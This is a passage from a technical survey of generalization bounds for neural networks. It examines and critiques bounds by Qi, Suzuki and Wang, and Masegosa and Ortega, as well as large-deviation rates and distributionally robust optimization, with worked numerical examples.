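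Since the bounds fall as γ falls, Qi also uses them to explain why penalising large weights helps. With all weights at zero, a network typically gives every label the same probability, which makes γ as small as it can be. A lemma then states that, near zero, the squared size of the weights gives both an upper and a lower bound on how far the predictions are from uniform. The lower bound fails for any network with two or more layers in which the last layer is the only path to the output. If that layer is zero, the output is zero, and shrinking the weights in the first layer has no effect on γ.

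### The number of possible inputs

For independent examples, Theorem 22 of Qi bounds the probability of a large gap:

Pr( |gap| ≥ ε ) ≤ N · |Y| · γ² · ( 1 − Σ P(z)² ) / (4nε²).

N is the number of distinct outputs the network produces over all possible inputs, and |Y| is the number of labels. The proof starts from the total variation distance, as the basic bound does. It then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound that distance in terms of the sum of squared differences between P̂ and P, whose mean is exactly (1 − Σ P(z)²)/n, and finishes with Markov's inequality. For ten equally common labels and no inputs, the bound is 0.067 at 95% confidence, the same as the 2024 bound under a uniform prior. The factor 1 − Σ P(z)² is largest for uniform data, so this theorem leads to the opposite of the earlier conclusion about such data.

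Qi's proof first bounds the distance between the distributions using |X|, the number of possible inputs, and this bound holds for any network. Qi then replaces |X| with N because the loss depends on an input only through the network's output. This replacement is valid for a network fixed in advance but not for one fitted to the sample. Than and Phan's proof has the same flaw.

The memorising network is a counterexample to Theorem 22. Suppose that, with the 10 million equally likely images and 10,000 training examples, the network gives one label a probability of 0.991 and each remaining label 0.001. The favoured label is the stored one for a training image and a randomly chosen one for any other image. The network has ten distinct outputs, so N · |Y| is 100. Theorem 22 then limits the probability of a gap above 0.89γ to about 0.3%, but the gap is about 0.90γ for practically every sample.

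With |X| restored, the bound is valid but useless for images. For the 60,000 binary images, its value at ε = γ is about 4 × 10²³¹, compared with 267 for the corresponding case of the 2024 bound. Both are vacuous, but the expected relative entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, while the squared differences make the bound grow with the number itself. Keeping N would not help much, because an output of ten 32-bit numbers can take up to 2³²⁰ values, which would still allow a bound of about 10⁹².

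Any such bound requires the number of possible inputs to be finite, and Qi assumes this throughout. Qi justifies the assumption by noting that computers store continuous measurements with finite precision, and adds that a task would be unlearnable if arbitrarily close inputs could have completely different label distributions. The second argument reasonably supports a smoothness assumption like Xu and Mannor's, but Theorem 22 has no such assumption, so two images that differ in one pixel count as unrelated. The bound therefore depends on the precision of the data format. Storing 256 shades of grey per pixel instead of two raises the number of possible images from about 10²³⁶ to about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and raises the bound by the same factor. Qi lists the effect of this choice among the open questions.

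### Experiments on training, not on generalization

In the introduction to *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi promises experiments on both trainability and generalization, but those in the February 2026 text concern only trainability. They include no measured generalization gap to compare with either theorem. Qi trained two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet18, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also on subsets of 16 images from each.

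They test a different theorem, which bounds the squared prediction error on the training data above and below by multiples of the squared gradient. The multiples depend on the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs. The measured error stayed between the bounds throughout, and its correlation with them, calculated over windows of four measurements, soon approached 1. For a single example, these bounds follow from linear algebra whenever the smallest eigenvalue is positive, so they would hold equally well for a network memorising random labels.

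## Suzuki and Wang: a bound from the Rényi entropy of the data

Qi's bounds are vacuous for images because they count every possible image, nearly all of which look like static and never occur in practice. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, replace this count with the Rényi entropy of the true distribution, which can give less weight to rare outcomes. Their bound does not depend on the size of the network or its weights. They conclude that even arbitrarily large models can have a small gap if there is enough data relative to the entropy.

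The bound requires a bounded loss, a symmetric training algorithm, and a set of possible examples that is finite or countably infinite. Suzuki and Wang treat countability as a fact rather than an assumption, since every input to a computer is a finite string of bits.

### Rényi entropy

For any α ≥ 0 other than 1, the Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(P) = ln( Σ P(z)^α ) / (1 − α).

The Rényi entropy H_α becomes the Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 0 it is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. One can read exp(H_α) as an effective number of outcomes. For K equally likely outcomes it equals K at every α, and for any other distribution it falls as α rises, because a larger α gives less weight to rare outcomes.

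The effective number of outcomes can depend heavily on the order α. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 99% and a billion others share the remaining 1% equally. The effective number is then about a billion at α = 0, 10 million at α = 1/2, and 1.3 at α = 1.

### Symmetric algorithms

A training algorithm is symmetric if the classifier it returns depends only on the histogram of the training examples and not on their order. Two examples are exhaustive search for the classifier with the lowest empirical risk and gradient descent on the full training set from a fixed starting point, with or without momentum.

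The bound does not cover stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, the methods that train most neural networks, because they process the data in random batches. Suzuki and Wang leave them to future work, but a small change to the argument would include them. If training first sorts the examples and then shuffles them using a random seed chosen independently of the data, the distribution of trained networks is the same as with shuffling alone. For each seed, the trained network then depends only on the histogram.

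### Theorem 10 and its proof

For a loss between 0 and L, Theorem 10 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃,

gap ≤ L · √( [ (κ + √(n ln(2/δ₃)/2)) · (3 ln n + ln(2π) + ln(1/δ₂)) + ln(1/δ₁) ] / (2n) ).

Here κ is the smallest value of n^α · exp((1 − α) · H_α(P)) for α between 0 and 1. It is an upper limit on the expected number of different outcomes in the sample. An outcome z appears with probability at most min(1, nP(z)), which is never more than (nP(z))^α. Summing (nP(z))^α over all outcomes gives the expression above.

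Up to constants, the bound is √(κ · ln n / n), so it is informative only if examples repeat often. With a million examples and 95% confidence, each distinct outcome must occur about 24 times on average for the bound to fall below L.

The proof uses a weighted union bound. Give every classifier h that training could return a weight w(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier with a failure probability of w(h) · δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

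gap ≤ L · √( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Because this bound is uniform, it covers the classifier that training returns. Suzuki and Wang set w(h) to the probability that n draws from P produce a histogram on which training returns h. Nobody can compute these weights without knowing P, but the proof only requires that they do not depend on the sample.

Symmetry keeps ln(1/w) small. If the order of the examples mattered, each sequence could lead to a different classifier, and ln(1/w) could average n times the Shannon entropy. The n would then cancel, and the bound would never shrink. With histograms, ln(1/w) is at most about

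n · D(P̂‖P) + (T/2) · ln(2πn),

where T is the number of different outcomes in the sample. To bound the relative entropy, the proof counts types and concludes that n · D(P̂‖P) is at most (T − 1) · ln(n − 1) + ln(1/δ₂) with high probability. It then replaces T with κ plus an allowance for chance.

The bound on the relative entropy is wrong. The proof counts the ways to divide n examples among T outcomes but leaves out the choice of which T outcomes appear. If 1,000 examples are drawn from a billion equally likely outcomes, they almost never include a repeat, so D(P̂‖P) is almost always ln(10⁹/10³), or 13.8 nats, while the lemma's bound is only 6.9. Theorem 10 is still true because it follows from an older and simpler bound on the total variation distance.

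### A simpler bound with the same ingredient

Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, bound the total variation distance one outcome at a time. The number of times that z appears in the sample has variance nP(z)(1 − P(z)), so the average error in its observed frequency is at most √(P(z)/n). Adding these errors and halving the sum gives

mean total variation ≤ ½ · Σ √(P(z)/n) = ½ · √( exp(H_½(P)) / n ).

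The last step follows from the definition of Rényi entropy of order 1/2. Berend and Kontorovich do not use the term Rényi entropy, and *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* calls exp(H_½) the half-norm of the distribution.

Replacing one training example changes the total variation distance by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the distance therefore exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single classifier fixed in advance.

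If H_½ is infinite or very large, a variant of the bound treats rare outcomes separately. For an outcome with probability below 1/n, the average error is at most 2P(z), which is smaller than √(P(z)/n) for the rarest outcomes. The mean total variation distance is therefore at most the total probability of the rare outcomes plus half the sum of √(P(z)/n) over the others. Berend and Kontorovich also prove a lower bound equal to a quarter of this upper bound minus 1/(2√n), so the upper bound is within a constant factor of the true mean unless it is itself of order 1/√n.

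The mean total variation distance is therefore at most 1.12 · √(κ/n), with the same κ as in Theorem 10. Theorem 10 multiplies κ/n by a further factor of at least (3 ln n + ln 2π)/2 under the square root, and its allowance for chance is also larger. So for two or more examples, Theorem 10 follows from the total variation bound. The total variation argument does not need a symmetric algorithm, so it covers networks trained with SGD or Adam directly, and its bound is two-sided.

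The difference in size is large. The table compares the two bounds for a loss between 0 and 1, a million examples and 95% confidence:

| True distribution | Theorem 10 | Berend and Kontorovich |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely outcomes | 0.24 | 0.017 |
| Probabilities proportional to 1/j², for j = 1, 2, 3, … | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| One outcome with 99%, a billion sharing 1% | 2.0 | 0.012 |

For the 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the direct L1 bound used earlier for ten labels gives 0.019. Two sources of looseness in Theorem 10 are easy to remove in this case. The theorem's allowance for chance adds about 1,400 to κ, although the sample cannot contain more than 1,000 different outcomes, and the last step of the proof loses a factor of two. Correcting both reduces the theorem's bound from 0.24 to about 0.11, which is still more than six times the total variation bound.

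### How fast the bounds shrink

Suzuki and Wang give convergence rates for three kinds of distribution: finite ones, those whose probabilities fall exponentially, and those that follow a power law, in which the jth most common outcome has a probability of at most a constant times j^(−γ). Their rates include only what they consider the main term. The allowance for chance in Theorem 10 contributes a term of order √(ln n)/n^(1/4), which eventually dominates unless the main term shrinks even more slowly. Ignoring constants, the rates for large n are:

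| True distribution | Main term | All of Theorem 10 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K outcomes | √(K ln n / n) | √(ln n) / n^(1/4) | √(K/n) |
| Exponential decay | ln n / √n | √(ln n) / n^(1/4) | 1/√n |
| Power law, γ = 3 | ln n / n^(1/3) | √(ln n) / n^(1/4) | 1/√n |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | ln n / n^(1/6) | ln n / n^(1/6) | 1/n^(1/3) |

Suzuki and Wang emphasise power laws because they are common in language. Zipf's law, for example, describes word frequencies with an exponent close to 1, and all these bounds converge very slowly for such exponents. At γ = 1.1, even without the logarithm, halving the bound in Theorem 10 takes about 4 million times as much data. Halving the total variation bound takes about 2,000 times as much.

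If the Shannon entropy is infinite, Theorem 10 is vacuous for every n. Suzuki and Wang call such distributions pathological and inherently unlearnable without further assumptions. But Berend and Kontorovich prove that the total variation distance goes to zero for every distribution on a countable set, although it can do so arbitrarily slowly. In Suzuki and Wang's example, it shrinks roughly like 1/ln n. Enough data would therefore still close any classifier's generalization gap, but the amount needed would be impractical.

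### How much data is necessary

Suzuki and Wang use a version of the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that the dependence on entropy is tight. In the usual form of the theorem, no learner does well on every problem when the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. For any learner, some labeling rule gives an expected error rate of at least 1/4 with two labels and at least 0.45 with ten. The birthday example, with n students sampled from a class of 2n, is a problem of this kind.

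A common objection to the original theorem is that its worst case is a uniform distribution over inputs, which real data do not follow. Suzuki and Wang therefore limit the entropy of the distribution. They prove that, for any learner with at most n₀ examples, there is a distribution on which the learner has the same minimum error as in the original theorem, and for which exp(H_α) is at most 2n₀ for every α from 0 to 1. The proof applies the original theorem to 2n₀ equally likely inputs.

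The worst case is therefore still a uniform distribution, but over fewer inputs. By the theorem, a guarantee that covers all distributions with a given entropy requires at least half as many examples as the effective number of outcomes. A particular non-uniform distribution can need far fewer. For the distribution with one 99% outcome, exp(H_½) is 10 million, but 10,000 examples are enough to keep every classifier's gap below 0.03 with 95% confidence.

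The necessary and sufficient sample sizes also match only in how they grow with the entropy. For 1,000 equally likely inputs, each with one correct label, the lower limit is 500 examples. Theorem 15, which converts Theorem 10 into a sufficient sample size, requires about 820 million to bring the gap below 0.1, while the total variation bound requires 29,000.

### The entropy of an image data set

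Applying these results to images requires an estimate of the images' entropy. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a reliable estimate would take far more examples than there are possible outcomes, which is at least as much data as learning needs. They conclude that their theory cannot explain in practice why existing large models succeed, and describe it as one possible scenario for the success of future models.

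A lower limit is easier to obtain, because a distribution with a small effective number of outcomes would produce repeats. Suppose that the 60,000 MNIST training images are all different. An image with a probability of 1/12,650 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least twice in 60,000 draws. Extending the argument to combinations of images gives an effective number of at least 160 million at every order up to 1, again with 95% confidence.

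With 160 million effective outcomes, lowering the mean total variation bound to 0.1 would take 4 billion images, about 67,000 times the size of MNIST. The true number of effective outcomes is probably much higher. If digits varied in 15 independent ways, with ten distinguishable settings for each, there would be 10¹⁵ outcomes, and reaching 0.1 would take 2.5 × 10¹⁶ images. Networks can learn from only 60,000 images because similar images tend to have the same label, but neither Rényi entropy nor Qi's bounds take similarity into account.

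*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* replaces the unknown entropy with the half-norm of the empirical distribution P̂, which we can calculate from the sample. This does not help with images, because when all n examples are different, the half-norm of P̂ is n, and dividing it by n gives 1 for any n.

### Random labels

Suzuki and Wang present their theorem as a direct explanation of why networks generalize badly when random labels replace the correct ones. If each input has one correct label, adding the label to the data does not change the entropy. If the label is uniformly random and independent of the input, the Rényi entropy of every order rises by ln|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. With ten labels, the effective number of outcomes is ten times as large. The sufficient sample size grows by the same factor, and the bound on the gap grows by a factor of at most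 √10, or about 3.2.

This does not account for the experiments. For a network trained on 60,000 images without repeats, Theorem 10 gives about 4.4 with either correct or random labels, because κ is already close to n with the correct labels and can never exceed it. Suzuki and Wang note that their comparison is meaningless when the best α is 1. They expect such cases to be rare, but these cases are normal for image data sets.

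Better data would not help much either. A network can reach zero training error on random labels only if almost no image appears twice, because copies of the same image would usually have different labels. But with so few repeats, the bound is vacuous for the correct labels too. So if a network can memorize random labels completely, entropy cannot explain why the same network generalizes well from correct ones.

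The explanation works on a smaller scale, where more entropy does mean a larger gap. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely images and a million training examples, so that each image appears about 1,000 times. With correct labels, a network that memorises them has no gap. With random labels, the best it can do on the training set is to give each image its most frequent label, which is right for about 11.5% of the training examples and 10% of new data. The gap rises from 0 to 0.015, and the total variation bound rises from 0.017 to 0.051. This increase in the gap is far below the 0.9 of a network that has memorised random labels.

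### Are uniform data better or worse?

Suzuki and Wang argue from entropy that the gap is smaller when the true distribution is less uniform. This appears to contradict Qi's claim that a more uniform sample means less uncertainty about the true distribution. *Error Bounds of Supervised Classification from Information-Theoretic Perspective* treats the negative Shannon entropy of the sample as equivalent, to a degree, to that uncertainty.

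The two claims concern different quantities. Qi fixes the sample and averages the relative entropy D(P̂‖P) over the true distributions that might have produced it. Suzuki and Wang fix the true distribution and bound the gap over possible samples. To compare them fairly, one can keep Qi's setting, with a uniform prior over the distributions of ten labels, and calculate the average total variation distance as well:

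| Sample of 10,000 labels | Expected D(P̂‖P), in nats | Expected total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of each | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| 9,901 of one and 11 of each other | 0.00046 | 0.002 |
| All of one | 0.00090 | 0.0009 |

Relative entropy is lowest for the balanced sample, as Qi predicts, but total variation is highest for it. This is because relative entropy measures each error relative to the label's probability. When every label is reasonably common, each contributes about (1 − P(y))/(2n), and the total for k labels is about (k − 1)/(2n) whether or not they are balanced. Total variation sums the absolute errors, which are small for rare labels.

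Total variation directly limits the gap, so Suzuki and Wang are right about the direction. Berend and Kontorovich show the same for a fixed true distribution on K outcomes, with their bound largest when that distribution is uniform. Qi's claim holds only for the expected relative entropy and also depends on the prior. A uniform prior pulls the estimated probabilities towards equality, so a balanced sample agrees with the prior better than a lopsided one does. A prior that favoured lopsided distributions could reverse the order.

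The sources also differ on noisy labels, which lower the deterministic bound in Qi's later work. When the 1,000 images have random labels, the conditional entropy of the labels in the sample is close to ln 10. For a network that never gives a label a probability below one in a million, this lowers Qi's bound from 13.8 to about 11.5 nats. The bound falls only because the noise raises the training loss, while the actual gap in the error rate rises from 0 to 0.015.

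## The large-deviation rate of a single classifier

Bounds on the distance between P̂ and P cover every possible classifier. For a single classifier fixed in advance, only its average loss matters, and that average can converge quickly to its expected value even when no image appears twice. Large-deviation theory gives the exponential rate at which the probability of a given deviation falls as the sample grows. This rate does not directly apply to a classifier chosen by training on the same sample.

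### The rate function and Sanov's theorem

Fix a classifier before drawing the sample. Let R be its risk, R̂ its empirical risk and ℓ its loss on a random new example. The cumulant generating function of R − ℓ is

J(λ) = ln E[ exp( λ(R − ℓ) ) ], for λ ≥ 0,

and the rate function is the largest value, over all such λ, of

I(a) = max ( λa − J(λ) ).

To see where this comes from, apply Markov's inequality to exp(nλ(R − R̂)). The examples are independent, so the mean of this quantity is exp(nJ(λ)). The probability that R̂ is at least a below R is therefore at most exp(−n(λa − J(λ))), and the best λ gives the Chernoff bound

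Pr( R − R̂ ≥ a ) ≤ e^(−n · I(a)).

Harald Cramér proved in 1938 that I(a) is the exact rate of decay as n grows. For the zero-one loss, I(a) is the binary relative entropy kl(R − a‖R).

For every loss, I(a) is also the smallest D(Q‖P) among distributions Q under which the classifier's average loss is at most R − a. The proof reweights P in favour of examples with a low loss. Let P_λ be proportional to P(z) · exp(−λℓ(z)). Writing out the logarithms gives, for any Q,

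D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_λ) + λ(R − E_Q[ℓ]) − J(λ).

The first term is never negative, and the second is at least λa, so D(Q‖P) is at least λa − J(λ) for every λ. Equality holds when Q is the P_λ whose average loss is R − a. Sanov's theorem thus reduces to Cramér's when we record only a sample's average loss. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) recalls the general rule, often called the contraction principle, that the rate of each value of a continuous function is the smallest rate among the points that map to it.

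### Two classifiers with the same risk

Suppose two classifiers both have a risk of 0.2. The steady one has a loss of 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The erratic one has a loss of 0 on 80% of examples and 1 on the rest. With 200 examples, how likely is each classifier to have an empirical risk of 0.15 or less?

| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the loss | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| I(0.05), in nats | 0.131 | 0.0084 |
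| Chernoff bound for R̂ ≤ 0.15 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.19 |
| Margin at 95% confidence | 0.017 | 0.066 |

The nearest Q for the steady classifier lowers the probability of the higher loss from 50% to 25%. For the erratic classifier, the nearest Q lowers the probability of a mistake only from 20% to 15%, so its relative entropy is far smaller. For small a, the rate is roughly a² divided by twice the variance of the loss.

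The last row uses the inverse rate function, the smallest value over λ > 0 of

I⁻¹(s) = min ( J(λ) + s ) / λ,

with s = ln(1/0.05)/200. It is the largest drop in average loss that any distribution within relative entropy s of P can produce. It can never exceed R minus the smallest possible loss.

### The PAC-Chernoff bound

Masegosa and Ortega (2025), in *PAC-Chernoff Bounds*, extend this margin to networks that training has chosen. They assume that each of p parameters can take k values, so there are k^p possible networks, and allow each a failure probability of δ/k^p. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them then satisfies

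R ≤ R̂ + I⁻¹(s), with s = ( p · ln k + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Each network has its own rate function, but they all share the same s. Networks that always produce the same losses need counting only once, which may reduce s somewhat. For infinite classes, Masegosa and Ortega point to *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (Casado Telletxea, Ortega Andrés and colleagues), which extends Cramér–Chernoff bounds to distributions over models.

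Much of their evidence comes from a small convolutional Inception network with 1,814,106 parameters. With 32-bit parameters and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, s is about 805 nats.

### What "perfectly tight" means

Masegosa and Ortega call the bound perfectly tight for interpolating networks. If the empirical risk is at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ

I⁻¹(s) ≤ R ≤ I⁻¹(s) + ε.

The right-hand inequality is the bound. The left-hand inequality holds for any s and any network, trained or not, because the inverse rate never exceeds the risk. So we can infer little from the tightness about how much the theorem rules out.

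For the zero-one loss, the inverse rate equals R exactly once s reaches −ln(1 − R), and the bound becomes R ≤ R̂ + R. The Inception network trained without extra regularization has a test error of 15.6% and reaches this point at 0.17 nats. The same network trained on random labels has a test error of 90% and reaches it at 2.3 nats. At 805 nats, the bound is tight for both only because it returns the error rate that was put into it.

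Solving for the unknown risk shows what the theorem does guarantee. With zero training error, it is equivalent to

R ≤ 1 − e^(−s),

which is the ordinary union bound for a finite class. At 805 nats the right-hand side differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁴⁹. For the inverse rate to fall below a risk of 15.6%, there would have to be about 130 training examples per parameter, or about 240 million images for this network.

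The logarithmic loss behaves almost the same way, although a network may never reach a loss of exactly zero. Suppose one new image in 10,000 has a loss below 0.001. Conditioning P on such images gives a distribution whose relative entropy to P is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so for any larger s the inverse rate is within 0.001 of the risk.

This also accounts for the paper's experiment on double descent, the pattern in which test loss rises and then falls again as networks grow. Masegosa and Ortega trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, stopping at a training loss of 0.01 or when the loss no longer improved:

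| Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 1.56 | 2.93 |
| 32,000 | 70.8% | 59.9% | 1.17 | 2.01 |
| 163,000 | 97.7% | 64.0% | 1.82 | 1.94 |
| 395,000 | 100% | 65.7% | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| 1,161,000 | 100% | 69.8% | 1.72 | 1.74 |

The bound follows the test loss up and down. But from 32,000 parameters onward s is at least 14 nats, so the bound is essentially the test loss plus the training loss. It would follow any test loss, whatever the reason for the rise and fall. (Test accuracy has no such hump.)

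### Estimating the rate from extra data

The rate function depends on P. Masegosa and Ortega estimate it by running the network once on held-out images, averaging the exponentials in J(λ) and searching for the best λ. They warn that the estimate of J is too low on average, because the logarithm of a sample mean tends to be lower than the logarithm of the true mean. This error makes the bound too low as well, so the estimated value is not guaranteed to bound the generalization gap.

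A large s makes the estimate uninformative too. With 10,000 held-out images, once s exceeds 9.2 nats, the estimated inverse rate is exactly the average loss on those images minus the smallest loss among them. Hoeffding's inequality can use the same images to bound the error rate directly, without counting parameters.

Masegosa and Ortega accept that the bound requires knowledge of P. They cite impossibility results for bounds based only on training data, and use theirs to explain why some interpolating networks generalize better than others. They call one network smoother than another if its rate function is at least as high for every gap up to some limit β. Their Theorem 4.6 states that an interpolating network's risk exceeds that of a less smooth one by at most ε, provided that β is at least the smoother network's I⁻¹(s).

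When s is large, the condition alone implies the conclusion. A rate function is finite only for gaps up to the risk minus the smallest possible loss. If both smallest losses are zero, and the first network's rate is at least as high as the second's for every gap up to the first network's risk, then the second network's risk cannot be lower than the first's, even if neither network has been trained on any data.

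### Regularization, invariance and augmentation

The theory still gives a common description of several training techniques, in terms of how they change the distribution of a network's losses. These are the Inception results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 0.65 | 304 |
| Random cropping | 86.9% | 0.58 | 309 |
| Weight penalty | 86.6% | 0.49 | 200 |
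| Both | 88.5% | 0.42 | 130 |
| Random labels | 10.1% | 5.52 | 311 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 2.30 | 593 |

The network trained with both techniques has a higher rate function than the standard one. The untrained network's rate function is also very high, because its loss is close to ln 10 on every image. A high rate means that the loss varies little from image to image, which is only desirable if the loss is also low.

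Masegosa and Ortega connect the weight penalty to the inverse rate through a bound that grows with the distance between the network's weights and those of a network whose loss is constant, such as one with all weights at zero. They assume the loss changes by at most a constant, the Lipschitz constant, times the change in the weights. When s is at least 1, the bound is √2 times this constant times the distance. On CIFAR-10, the zero-weight network has a loss of 2.30. To bring the loss on any training image close to zero, the product of the constant and the distance must be at least about 2.30, so the bound is at least about 3.26, which is worse than the loss from guessing. The bound gives a reason to prefer smaller weights, but it cannot explain a test loss of 0.49. A similar bound uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and requires a strictly log-concave density, which excludes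 data with several separate clusters.

They also prove that the interpolating network with the smallest I⁻¹(s) has nearly the lowest risk available, so they call the inverse rate an optimal regularizer. At s = 805 nats, minimising the inverse rate amounts to minimising the risk.

For invariant architectures, they assume that nature first draws an image and its label and then transforms the image at random, for example by shifting it. If a network gives the same output before and after the shift, its losses do not change, so its risk and rate function stay the same. For other networks, they prove that the rate falls if the change in loss is independent of the original loss. This independence is hard to believe. A loss of zero cannot fall, so if some images have zero loss, independence would mean that no transformation ever lowers the loss on any image.

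A test with shuffled pixels illustrates the effect without that assumption. Applying one fixed permutation to the pixels of every training and test image destroys the local patterns that convolutional layers use. All the networks reach at least 99.99% training accuracy. Inception's test accuracy falls from 74.1% to 42.5%, and its test loss rises from 1.00 to 2.45. Pixel order is irrelevant to a fully connected network, and one with 1,735,178 parameters goes only from 51.7% to 51.1%, with a test loss of 3.29 both times. Each architecture's parameter count stays the same, so p · ln k cannot account for the difference. The rate function does reflect it, but computing that function requires measuring the losses on new images.

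Data augmentation replaces the loss on an image with its average over many transformed copies. Averaging leaves the expected loss unchanged and, by Jensen's inequality, cannot lower the rate function. But this compares two losses of the same network, and at 805 nats both inverse rates are close to the same risk. The theorem also averages over copies of the unobserved original images. Averaging over copies of the observed images is equivalent if the transformations form a group and are equally likely, but random crops and rotations of up to 20 degrees do not form a group.

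### Rate functions as training tools

Later work tries to put the rate function to use during training. Hu, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Near-Optimal Regularization in Deep Learning via the Inverse-Rate Regularizer*, estimate the inverse rate from small batches of training data and add it to the training loss. The effect is to give less weight to examples that the network already predicts confidently. They tested it on 19 convolutional networks that already used a weight penalty and augmentation. Masegosa (2026), in *From PAC-Chernoff Bounds to Practice*, reported newer results for the same comparison:

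| Networks improved, out of 19 | CIFAR-10, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | CIFAR-100, 2025 | CIFAR-100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Logarithmic loss | 14 | 18 | 16 | 19 |
| Calibration error | 11 | 17 | 14 | 19 |

The method mostly makes the predicted probabilities more trustworthy, but it often lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-100, a VGG19 network's test loss fell from 1.78 to 1.40 while its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. In the 2025 tests, Hu and colleagues chose each network's settings by its validation loss, which favours improvements in loss. The optimal λ was too unstable to estimate, so they tuned it by hand.

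The estimate is also uninformative at interpolation, when every training loss is near zero. The estimated J is then near zero too, whether the labels are correct or random. Hu and colleagues list held-out data as a possible remedy for the bias.

These results don't explain why ordinary training tends to find good interpolating networks. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) use large deviations to count good interpolating classifiers in two simple models with Gaussian data. When there are few examples per dimension, all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolating classifiers perform almost equally well. Gradient descent finds one that outperforms the vast majority in this regime, but a union bound weights them all equally.

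Noise from SGD's small random batches may steer training toward flatter minima, where the losses are more concentrated. Learning rate and batch size affect how strong this bias is. The thesis chapter *Generalization in Neural Networks* describes this proposed mechanism, and *A large deviation theory analysis on the implicit bias of SGD* (Ortega and Pérez, 2026) also addresses SGD's role.

In *Correcting Optimizer Selection Bias via Large Deviation Hazards*, Zerio and Masegosa present SGDR, a method that uses estimated rate functions to accept or reject batches. Across nine architectures for images and graphs, SGDR matched or improved on the baseline's task performance and sharply reduced calibration error, with a fraction of the gradient updates that standard SGD needs.

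## Training against every distribution close to the sample

Distributionally robust optimization turns closeness between sample and source into a training method. Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss under P̂. Robust training considers every distribution Q within some distance r of P̂, a set known as the ambiguity set, and looks for the classifier whose worst average loss over that set is lowest:

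minimise, over classifiers, max { E_Q[ℓ] : Q within r of P̂ }.

If the set of distributions within relative entropy r of the empirical distribution P̂ contains the true distribution P, each classifier's risk is at most its worst-case expected loss over the set. This bound holds for all classifiers simultaneously, so it also holds for the one that training picks. At r = 0 the set contains only P̂, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

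### An optimality result from Sanov's theorem

Many distances could define the set. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, looked for the best estimate of the risk among those that are rarely too low. They required the probability that the risk exceeds the estimate to decay at least as fast as e^(−rn), for every classifier and every possible true distribution. The empirical risk does not meet this requirement because, by the central limit theorem, it underestimates the risk of a fixed classifier about half the time, however large the sample.

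The worst-case loss over the ball D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r is the lowest of all estimates that satisfy the guarantee. The proof of this assumes n independent examples from a finite set of d outcomes, a closed and bounded set of decisions (here, network weights), a loss that varies continuously with the decision, and estimates that are continuous functions of P̂ and the decision. The zero-one loss is not continuous in the weights, so the optimality proof does not cover it, but the guarantee still holds.

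The guarantee follows from Sanov's theorem. If D(P̂‖P) ≤ r, then P is in the ball and the estimate is at least the true expected loss. The estimate can be too low only when D(P̂‖P) exceeds r, and the probability of that decays at least like e^(−rn).

To prove optimality, suppose that another estimate is lower than the worst-case loss for some classifier and some sample distribution P̂₀. The Q that produces the worst case can be shifted slightly so that D(P̂₀‖Q) is below r but the classifier's loss under Q still exceeds the other estimate. If this shifted Q were the true distribution, the probability of drawing a sample close to P̂₀ would decay more slowly than e^(−rn). By continuity, the other estimate is too low on all such samples, so it fails the requirement.

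For a finite sample, Van Parys and colleagues bound the failure probability by (n + 1)^d · e^(−rn). With d = 10 labels, n = 10,000 examples and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.04%. Adding four yes/no features gives d = 160 input-label pairs, and the bound then guarantees nothing until r reaches 0.147, where it falls below 1. For the same 160 pairs, Agrawal's tighter bound gives 95% confidence at r = 0.0192.

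In this result, "optimal" describes how low the estimate is, to first order in the exponent, and does not imply that the chosen classifier has the lowest risk. If r is fixed, the estimate stays too high even with unlimited data. In *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making*, Salač, Kupper and Sutter (2025) let the user trade the decay rate against this loss of consistency. They also extend the result to other data, such as Markov chains, by replacing relative entropy with the rate function of the process. They note that researchers usually choose the radius by cross-validation, which often works well but lacks rigorous guarantees.

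### The direction of the divergence

Van Parys and colleagues point out that earlier work often used the ball D(Q‖P̂) ≤ r instead. Every distribution Q in this ball gives zero probability to outcomes outside the sample, so it can only reweight the training examples.

*RAD-TFM* (2026), on foundation models for tabular data, uses this direction of the relative entropy. It proves that the worst-case weights over a finite set are proportional to p_i · exp(ℓ_i/η), where p_i is the reference weight of item i, ℓ_i is its loss, and the radius determines η. Weight therefore grows exponentially with loss. If the radius is large enough, all the weight goes to the items with the highest loss. For 50,000 equally weighted examples with a single worst one, this happens when the radius reaches ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

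*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies a ball of the same kind to the alignment of language models and uses its dual form:

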